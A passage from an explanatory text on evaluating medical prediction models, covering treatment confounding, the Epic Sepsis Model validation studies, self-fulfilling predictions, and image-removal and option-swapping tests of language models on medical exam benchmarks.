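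A correlation can be negative in three quarters of the cases and strongly positive overall. An invented example with three models shows how this can happen.

| Model | Home accuracy | Accuracy on 77% of external cases | Accuracy on the other 23% | External accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 75% | 40% | 67% |
| B | 75% | 74% | 60% | 71% |
| C | 80% | 73% | 80% | 75% |

Model C is the worst of the three for most patients, but only by two points, and its large gains on the rest raise its average. A negative correlation shows the direction of the trend but not its size. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. That is possible, but a correlation of −0.60 across many models doesn't show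 where the best one ranks or how many more patients it would misdiagnose.

### Would a search always find something?

A reader could object that anyone who searches through enough subsets will find one with a negative correlation, so Salaudeen and colleagues compared their subsets with random ones and with the cases that the models most often got wrong. The table gives the chest X-ray correlations from the paper's appendix. For the subset of 55,000, the appendix gives −0.46 but the main text gives −0.60.

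| Number of X-rays | OODSelect | Random cases | Hardest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | −0.98 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| All 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The random subsets show that a smaller sample alone doesn't reverse the correlation. They can't show whether the search exploited chance differences between models, because they weren't chosen by a search. The held-out models are a better test of this. The researchers used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose the settings and 20% for the final correlations. The correlation was still negative in the final 20%, where it should have disappeared if it came only from chance differences between the models used in the search. The negative correlation also persisted, more weakly, when the models in the final test had entirely different architectures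 from those in the search.

Difficulty partly explains the result for small subsets, since the 7,500 hardest X-rays also had a negative correlation, but it can't explain the result for 55,000 X-rays. The search had little success on some datasets, such as a collection of sketches of animals and objects, where it found a clearly negative correlation in only about 6% of the images.

Wrong labels in the external data might still explain the negative correlation. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a better model is more likely to disagree with the label and be marked wrong. Mislabelled X-rays need not make up most of the subset. Because the search can leave out the 16,433 X-rays on which better models gain the most, a modest number of wrong labels might be enough to make the correlation negative in the rest. A radiologist could test this by relabelling a sample of the selected images. Developers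 could test for a particular shortcut by retraining the models on data in which the suspected cue is balanced and checking whether the negative correlation disappears.

The subset is also hard to describe in medical terms. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, or with an enlarged central chest area. But the label for less common pleural conditions was only slightly more frequent in the subset (68%) than in the full set (61%), so a random sample of the same size would include almost as many of these patients. The subset also differed in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. These differences can guide further tests, but they don't identify the cue.

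The evidence for tumour slides is less consistent. In a subset of 60,000 images from one Camelyon17 hospital, the correlation was −0.62. It was 0.28 when the researchers used only the models' ranks, which limits the influence of a few unusual models. For the 55,000 chest X-rays, the rank correlation was still negative (−0.32).

A hospital considering a single finished product can't run OODSelect, because the method needs hundreds of comparable models. Developers who train on the same public collections can use the subsets that Salaudeen and colleagues released. If a new version scores higher on test data from the same source as its training data but lower on one of these subsets, they can examine the cases that only the new version gets wrong before they replace the old one.

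## Checking predictions that depend on how patients are treated

The tests described so far compare a model's answers with recorded labels. If the label is a later outcome, such as death or organ failure, it depends partly on the treatment the patient received. A model trained on such records learns each patient's risk under the care that hospitals gave at the time. That risk is the right figure for planning how many beds a ward will need, as long as care stays the same, but it can be badly wrong for deciding whom to treat, because the decision changes the care.

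### Risk under past care and risk under a chosen treatment

Let x stand for a patient's features, Y = 1 for death and T for the treatment. An ordinary model estimates

P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the share of patients with features x who died, whatever treatment each of them received. Someone choosing a treatment t needs

P(Y = 1 | X = x, do(T = t)),

the share who would die if every patient with those features received t. The "do" marks an intervention rather than an observation.

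The first quantity is an average over past treatment decisions:

P(Y = 1 | X = x) = Σ_t P(Y = 1 | X = x, T = t) × P(T = t | X = x).

Suppose a hospital gave a drug to 90% of a group of patients. Of the treated patients, 5% died, compared with 40% of the untreated patients. The group's mortality was 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. A model that predicts 8.5% is accurate, but a doctor who withholds the drug because the predicted risk is low could raise mortality to around 40%.

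Even the 5% and the 40% may be misleading, because doctors do not choose treatments at random. The next table shows invented results for 1,000 pneumonia patients with the same model inputs.

| Patients | Intensive care: deaths / patients | Ordinary care: deaths / patients |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 80 / 400 (20%) | 40 / 100 (40%) |
| Mild cases | 5 / 100 (5%) | 40 / 400 (10%) |
| All | 85 / 500 (17%) | 80 / 500 (16%) |

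Intensive care halves mortality in severe and mild cases alike, yet overall it appears to do slight harm. Severity is a confounder here, because doctors sent most of the severe cases to intensive care and those patients were more likely to die anyway. If the records contain severity, z, an analyst can correct for it:

P(Y = 1 | X = x, do(T = t)) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | X = x, T = t, Z = z) × P(Z = z | X = x).

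Half of the patients are severe cases, so mortality would be 12.5% if everyone received intensive care and 25% if no one did. The calculation is valid only under certain assumptions:

- The records contain every variable that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.
- Some patients of every kind received each treatment. If doctors had sent all 500 severe cases to intensive care, the records could not show what happens to such patients without it.
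- The treatment is the same in the records as it will be in use, and treating one patient does not affect another, as it might when beds are scarce.
- The analyst adjusts only for variables from before the treatment decision. Blood pressure measured after a drug already includes part of the drug's effect.

An analyst can check the second assumption in the data and the fourth from time stamps. An analyst cannot confirm the first from any dataset, because a doctor may have acted on a patient's appearance without recording it. Trials assign treatment at random to avoid this problem.

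### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tested machine learning for predicting pneumonia patients' probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one of the two datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

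Another method in the project produced readable if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. This was true in the data because doctors usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia directly to intensive care, where treatment was effective enough to bring their mortality below the average. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

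A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home, without the care that had produced their low mortality. Caruana and colleagues write that asthmatics are at much higher risk than other patients outside hospital. In the notation above, P(death | asthma) was low and P(death | asthma, do(send home)) was high. Too few asthmatics had gone home for the records to give a good estimate of the second probability. A retrospective test would not have exposed the problem, because asthmatics in the test set had received the same intensive care.

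The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They could have removed this pattern, for example by retraining without the asthmatics, but they could not tell what other similar patterns the networks contained. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, a network might have recommended sending them home too. The project therefore chose a logistic regression model for use with patients. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but a person could see the weight on asthma and change it.

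Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the other dataset, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a generalised additive model, which calculates risk by adding up a separate curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original researchers had not noticed. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the 1990s network had probably learned that chest pain and heart disease were protective too. The original researchers would not have known, because the rule-based method had produced no rules about either condition. Their caution therefore seems justified.

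Correcting the asthma effect takes medical knowledge. Setting the weight for asthma to zero gives an asthmatic the same predicted risk as an otherwise similar patient, which is still too low if the asthmatic is sent home. The records provide little evidence of how much higher it should be. A retrospective test would also tend to favour the dangerous, uncorrected model on asthmatics, because their recorded outcomes reflect the care they received at the time.

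The uncorrected model is the right one for some purposes. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers it good for health insurers but thinks it needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under existing care and does not plan to change that care.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Past care can also distort a model through its inputs. In the pneumonia data, patients who weren't tested for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors typically didn't order the test for patients who appeared healthy. If a model relies on whether doctors ordered a test, its predictions may reflect only what the doctors already suspect.

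This became a major concern with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so a warning is most useful before doctors start treatment. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, developed the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. The first version was a logistic regression that calculated a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give when they suspect an infection.

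*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, Epic's sepsis prediction model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, so its sensitivity was 33%. About 12% of the hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis. A clinician who reassessed patients whenever the score exceeded 6 would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity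 of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

Part of the gap between the two sets of AUCs came from how Epic labelled sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. A model trained on that label learns to predict what clinicians have already recognised.

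Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich also quotes the company's argument that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time and whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

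A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also lower the sensitivity, which was already only 33%, and leave the AUC unchanged. The point about the 183 patients is stronger, because they are the ones an alert could have helped. For each of these patients, clinicians would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 hospitalisations, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly staff can check an alert. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality, but other improvements in care could produce the same association.

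### Scoring the predictions made before clinicians act

Wong, Otles and colleagues had counted predictions up to the onset of sepsis, but doctors often begin treatment before a patient meets the formal criteria. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, therefore looked for the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. The signs they used were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and measurements of lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. Their data covered 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, with 3,766 cases of sepsis. In 84.8% of these cases, at least one of the orders came before the patient met the criteria.

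| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of hospitalisations, so an alert from before the first order gave almost no information about the patient. The AUC fell most, to 0.53, when the researchers excluded predictions made after a blood culture order, and least, to 0.61, when they excluded those made after an order for fluids. Doctors often order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that she suspects some of the model's inputs encode this suspicion. Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model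 in clinical use and published on its benefits for patients.

The drop has other causes too. Records contain less information early in a stay, with a median of 22 orders by the first sign of suspicion and 79 by the time patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues compared cases with similar amounts of data and still found a drop, though it was smaller where more data were available. They also trained a simple baseline on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. About 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop may therefore be unrelated to its use of orders.

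The scoring method probably exaggerated the contrast. The researchers used each hospitalisation's highest score up to the cut-off, and the highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few. Patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours and the others for 86, which favours the model when all predictions until discharge count. But half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, so an early cut-off leaves them with few scores. This could explain an AUC below 0.5. The conclusion that the model gave clinicians little useful warning at this hospital still holds, because sensitivity before the first order was only 20%.

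### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, from company documents, that Epic began recommending training the model on each hospital's own data, adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. The inputs still include medication and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), so the predictions could still partly reflect doctors' suspicion of sepsis.

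Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version during live use in 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They repeated the check for clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, using orders for antibiotics, lactate and cultures as signs of suspicion. The last two columns below show results at a threshold that detects 60% of sepsis cases.

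| Health system | AUC before sepsis criteria | AUC before clinicians acted | Median warning before clinicians acted | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours | 20% |

The new version's AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, which is good evidence that it depends much less on what clinicians have already noticed. The old version did worse on the same patients, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 before the patients met the sepsis criteria. These are still higher than the 0.62 in Kamran and colleagues' study, so the choice of patients and the definition of sepsis must account for part of the new version's high scores. The 2026 study included people who only visited the emergency department.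 At Emory and MetroHealth, half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, and many were probably easy to recognise as low-risk.

The results also exclude some of the sickest patients. The new version is unreliable in the first hour if a patient has no blood count, so Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no count. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases.

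The study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics as signs of a suspected infection. If a live alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient may count as a case of sepsis and the alert as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, and that all four health systems had already used alerts from the old one. The rate could stay the same even if different patients were counted. The old version ran silently during the study, so any such effect would have favoured the new one. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) raises the same concern about live alerts from the old version in two emergency departments.

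False alarms remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours. Performance also depends on how it is measured. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the new version's AUC was 0.86 when each hospitalisation counted once and 0.62 when every prediction counted separately. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found that its accuracy and how far in advance it warned varied considerably with the definition of sepsis.

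A warning can come before the formal onset of sepsis but after clinicians might have started treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 definition, which Wong, Currey and colleagues also used. At Emory, the new version's warnings came a median of 1.9 hours before that point. Clinicians may act sooner when reading a written case than when busy on a ward, but the comparison suggests that developers should measure warnings against the time of treatment as well as the time when patients meet the definition.

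As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

A model can also harm patients and appear more accurate as a result. In an invented group of 200 patients who all receive a treatment, a model flags 100 as likely to die. Of these, 40 die, compared with 10 of the 100 it does not flag. If the hospital decides that treating the flagged patients is futile and stops, 60 of them die instead of 40.

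| | Everyone treated | Flagged patients untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 60 |
| Deaths among 100 unflagged patients | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 86% |
| Specificity | 60% | 69% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The AUC, which for a yes-or-no flag is the average of sensitivity and specificity, has risen by 0.07 while 20 more people have died. A calibration check would reveal the change, because the model predicted that 40% of the flagged patients would die and 60% did. But a common response is to update the model to predict 60%, which makes the predictions match the outcomes again while the flagged patients still go untreated.

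van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, analyse such cases formally. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if some group of patients then has worse outcomes than before. Their own hypothetical example concerns radiotherapy that relieves symptoms in patients with terminal cancer. To avoid overtreatment, a hospital reserves it for those whom a model expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would benefit most no longer receive it. They die sooner, as the model predicted.

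Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment helps everyone and doctors give it only to patients with a good predicted outcome, the model is always self-fulfilling, however well it did on historical data. The proof assumes a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1, even though the treatment effects were not unusually large. Doctors rarely follow a score so strictly, which should weaken the effect. But the researchers note that doctors do use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

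They also show that a change in AUC can't be interpreted without knowing what doctors did before and what they do now.

| Before the model | With the model, doctors treat | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one treated | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone treated | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
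| Everyone treated | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

Good calibration is no safer a goal. If a model's predictions match outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, then outcomes for patients with the same features have not changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that in this setting the model was useless for deciding on treatment.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

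A model's measured accuracy can fall because its warnings led to effective treatment. Suppose none of the 200 invented patients initially receives the treatment, and again 40 flagged and 10 unflagged patients die. The hospital then treats everyone the model flags, and deaths among them fall to 10. The model helped save 30 lives, but its AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.50 because the two groups now have the same mortality.

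Retraining on the new records would make matters worse. Flagged patients die no more often than others in those records because, as with asthma, treatment lowered their risk. The retrained model would therefore assign no extra risk to the warning signs. If the hospital then stopped treating these patients, 40 of them would die, as before.

Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this process with data from 130,000 critical care admissions at two health systems. They modelled the use of one system that predicted death and another that predicted acute kidney injury. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises the losses in three scenarios:

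- A hospital used the mortality model and then retrained it once on the resulting data. It lost 9% to 39% of its specificity.
- A hospital used the kidney model first and then trained a new mortality model. The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, although no one had used it before.
- A hospital used both models at the same time. Each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

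The losses in the last two scenarios mean that a hospital can't judge a model in isolation. A kidney alert that leads doctors to change a patient's drugs or fluids also changes that patient's risk of death, which changes the data that developers use to train and test the mortality model. The exact percentages depend on how often doctors respond to alerts and how much their response helps, both of which the researchers had to simulate.

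HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that no method of updating the models worked in every case. Keeping the original model avoids training on altered outcomes, but it can't adapt to new equipment or new kinds of patients. Leaving out everyone who received an alert would remove most of the high-risk patients, whose data are the most useful for training. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* emphasises the need to keep track of people affected by predictions. With a record of each alert and the response to it, analysts can try to estimate risk under a particular treatment, subject to the assumptions listed earlier.

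### Questions to settle before deployment

The clinicians who will use a model should help to answer these questions, since many of the answers are not in the data.

| Question | How to answer it | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| What action follows the prediction? | Write down who will get more care and who will get less, and compare this with the care that similar patients received in the training data | Low-risk patients will lose a treatment that may have made their risk low, or high-risk patients will lose one that helps them |
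| Which inputs record a clinician's suspicion? | Go through the orders, drugs, transfers and missing tests with clinicians, and compare the model with a baseline that has none of these inputs | The model's advantage over the baseline disappears before clinicians act |
| At what moment do testers score the prediction? | Recalculate sensitivity and AUC using only predictions from before the first relevant order | Most of the correct alerts come after that order |
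| Do clinicians' orders also determine the label? | Read the definition of the outcome, and have clinicians review a sample of cases without seeing the alerts | An alert can create the case that it appears to predict |
| Will the records show who received an alert and what staff did? | Check that the hospital stores each score, its time and the response | Nobody will be able to tell a prevented outcome from a false alarm |

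## Testing language and image models on medical exam questions

Language models such as GPT-5 and Gemini answer questions in ordinary text, and many also accept images. Developers often test their medical ability with multiple-choice questions from licensing exams or medical journals. These questions are retrospective data, like old hospital records, because people wrote and answered them before the model was tested. A model can score well by using features of the exam that are absent from a consultation.

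Many of the questions are public, and developers train language models on text from the web. The training data may therefore include the test questions and their answers, the same kind of leakage as duplicates in a molecular dataset. Exam questions also list a few possible answers, which clinicians don't have when they see a patient. If a question includes an image, the model may be able to infer some of what it shows from the text alone. For example, it can infer that there is a fracture from a question about which type of fracture is visible.

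*Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* notes that the best models score close to the maximum on several public benchmarks, so the scores are a weaker measure of how well a model generalises and barely distinguish the leading models.

### Removing the image

Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research altered exam questions in several ways to find out what models' scores depend on. They released a preprint in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. In the preprint, they tested models on 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), with and without each question's image. They then repeated the test on 175 NEJM questions they had hand-picked because the right answer requires the image. Guessing among the five options would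 score 20%.

| Model | 743 questions, with image | Without image | 175 questions, with image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

The results for the 743 questions are weak evidence of a shortcut, because many medical questions describe the patient in detail and a good doctor could answer some of them without the picture. On 1,141 questions from the medical journal *JAMA*, GPT-5's score fell by less than four points without the images, but clinicians who reviewed that set judged that most of the questions could be answered from the text.

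GPT-5 answered 66 of the 175 selected questions correctly without the image. Guessing would give about 35, and a difference this large would almost never occur by chance. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + 0.2(1 − k). For an accuracy of 37.7%, k is 22%, so GPT-5 needed some usable information on only about a fifth of the questions.

GPT-4o's 3.4% is far below chance because it often refused to answer without the image. A doctor would want it to refuse, but a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Gu and colleagues combine five tests into a robustness score, part of which deducts the accuracy a model loses when the images are removed. That deduction is about 0.12 for GPT-4o and 0.07 for GPT-5, so GPT-4o's refusals make it look more fragile. Another part deducts only accuracy above chance on the 175 questions, so the same refusals don't lower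 GPT-4o's score there. Reporting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately would be clearer.

### Shuffling and replacing the options

Gu and colleagues shuffled the answer options of the 175 questions to test whether models had learned that the right answer tends to appear in a certain position. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions, while o4-mini's did not change. With the images, GPT-5's accuracy rose by almost five points, although shuffling should not make a question easier. Changes of this size could easily be noise. All the models except GPT-4o stayed well above 20% without the images, so position can explain only a small part of their accuracy above that level.

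Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. The researchers kept the right answer and replaced one to four of the wrong ones with other plausible diagnoses.

| Wrong options replaced | GPT-5 without image | GPT-5 with image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

GPT-5's advantage without the image had disappeared by the time all four wrong options were replaced, so the original wrong options must have helped it. It may have recognised the whole question from its list of options, or inferred the answer by comparing them. Question writers often start with the right answer and add diagnoses that resemble it, so the option that has most in common with the others is a good guess. The rise in accuracy with the image suggests that the new options were easier to rule out by looking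 at it, so the altered questions were not equivalent to the originals.

In another version, the researchers replaced one wrong option with the word "unknown". Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, which they interpret as a possible sign that models eliminate options by pattern. Its accuracy would be similar if it never chose "unknown" and redistributed those answers in proportion among the other options. If its wrong answers were originally spread evenly, each wrong option attracted about 15.6% of its answers, so its accuracy would become 37.7/(100 − 15.6), or about 45%. It is more worrying that GPT-5 seldom chose "unknown" when it had no image.

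### Why a model can beat chance without the image

Only some of the possible explanations are shortcuts, and the tests above do not fully separate them.

| What helps the model | Would it help with real patients? | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| It remembers the published question | No | Write new questions of the same kind after the model's training data were collected |
| The options point to the right answer | No, because there is no list | Ask for a diagnosis without giving options |
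| The text describes the patient's illness | Yes, if real users supply the same details | Have doctors answer from the text alone |
| Some diseases are more common than others | Yes, if they are equally common where the model is used | Compare the model with a rule that always picks the most common disease listed |

If the most common disease on the list were the right answer to 38% of the questions, a rule that always chose it would do as well as GPT-5 did without the images. A doctor who has to guess would sensibly favor common diseases too. But journals tend to publish unusual cases, so how often a disease appears in an exam may be a poor guide to how often it appears in a clinic.

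A sensible guess is still dangerous if the user thinks the model read it from the image. In a manual review, Gu and colleagues found correct answers justified by features that were not in the image. A plausible explanation is therefore not evidence that the model used the image.

### Swapping the image

Masking part of an X-ray or removing the image leaves an unusual input. Gu and colleagues also replaced the image with one showing another of the listed diseases, which made a previously wrong option correct. On 40 questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 120, so each model probably answered each question three times. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 40 different questions.

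A model that ignored the images would have repeated its original answers. The 83.3% that had been right were now wrong, so it would have scored at most 16.7%, much lower than GPT-5 did. GPT-5 must therefore have used the new image in many cases.

The 32-point fall could come from the models repeating a familiar answer or misreading the new picture. In one published example, the original picture showed a Chiari malformation, in which part of the brain extends into the spinal canal. When the researchers substituted an image of a cerebral aneurysm, all five models answered Paget disease. That was neither the old answer nor the new one, so it looks like a misreading. The substitutes came from an image search, and although the researchers checked each one, some may have been harder to interpret than the journal's pictures. Counting how often a wrong answer repeats the original answer would help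 separate the two causes.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, used a cleaner version of this test. They asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, then replaced each X-ray with one for which the opposite answer was right. A model that read the X-rays perfectly would change every answer. Four systems repeated about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. Another answered yes whatever the image showed, and one changed its answers without following the label. A medical model that received only the question text was right 55.3% of the time, more often than two of the systems that were given the X-rays.

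### Later models and memorised benchmarks

The *Nature Medicine* paper describes old models. By March 2026, three months before that paper appeared, *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) had tested the newer GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced these models too, so the percentages in both papers are not estimates for current products, but the tests are easy to repeat.

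Asadi and colleagues gave models the questions from six benchmarks without the images and didn't tell them that anything was missing. They report that the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy on average, and that the three medical benchmarks were among the most vulnerable. Guessing inflates this figure. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 was right 65.5% of the time with the images and 43.9% without them, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. After subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both scores, it kept 52%. The inflation is larger on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%.

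Some of the paper's figures also contradict Asadi and colleagues' claim that every model's accuracy without images was greater than what the images added. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and 77.8% with them, so the images added 39.9 points. Images also added more than the model's image-free accuracy on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images. The results for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fit the claim on both benchmarks.

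Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised the models' accuracy significantly. The name may have helped them recall leaked test questions, or only the patterns typical of that benchmark. To measure how well a model could score from patterns alone, the researchers trained a small text-only model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. The base model was released a year before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions. The text-only model still beat all the leading models on a held-out test set, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

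Like the nuisance-only model for hip fractures, this text-only model doesn't show how much the leading models use such patterns, since nobody had trained those models specifically on ReXVQA's question style. Beating radiologists at ReXVQA also doesn't mean that the text-only model can diagnose anyone, because it never receives an X-ray.

Asking a model to guess may underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell in most categories of questions. They infer that GPT-5.1 uses hidden patterns only when it behaves as though an image were present, but acknowledge that they did not identify the mechanism. Testers should therefore also try leaving out the image without comment.

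Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on the remaining questions. The drop overstates the effect of answering without the image. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so the method would remove about half of a flawless benchmark. It also tends to keep questions whose text points to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below chance. The researchers therefore recommend using the cleaned set only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

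More recent models also diagnosed images that did not exist. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a description of a patient but no image. Claude diagnosed melanoma in nearly every response about a 65-year-old white man's mole, and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, for a 32-year-old Black woman's chest X-ray. Both diseases are associated with these groups, but base rates don't justify the diagnoses, because most moles are harmless at any age and most young Black women don't have sarcoidosis. Some responses included a note in the text that the image was missing but still named a disease in the separate diagnosis field. Software that reads only that field would pass on the diagnosis without the note.

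### When none of the listed answers is right

Text-only exam questions also allow shortcuts. Bedi and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions, and replaced the right answer in some of them with "None of the other answers." A model that matches familiar wording may choose a familiar wrong option, when it should work out the answer and notice that it is missing. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* describes the failures as dramatic. Bedi and colleagues had suspected that models relied on pattern matching because most did poorly on clinical decision support and administrative tasks in an earlier set of benchmarks.

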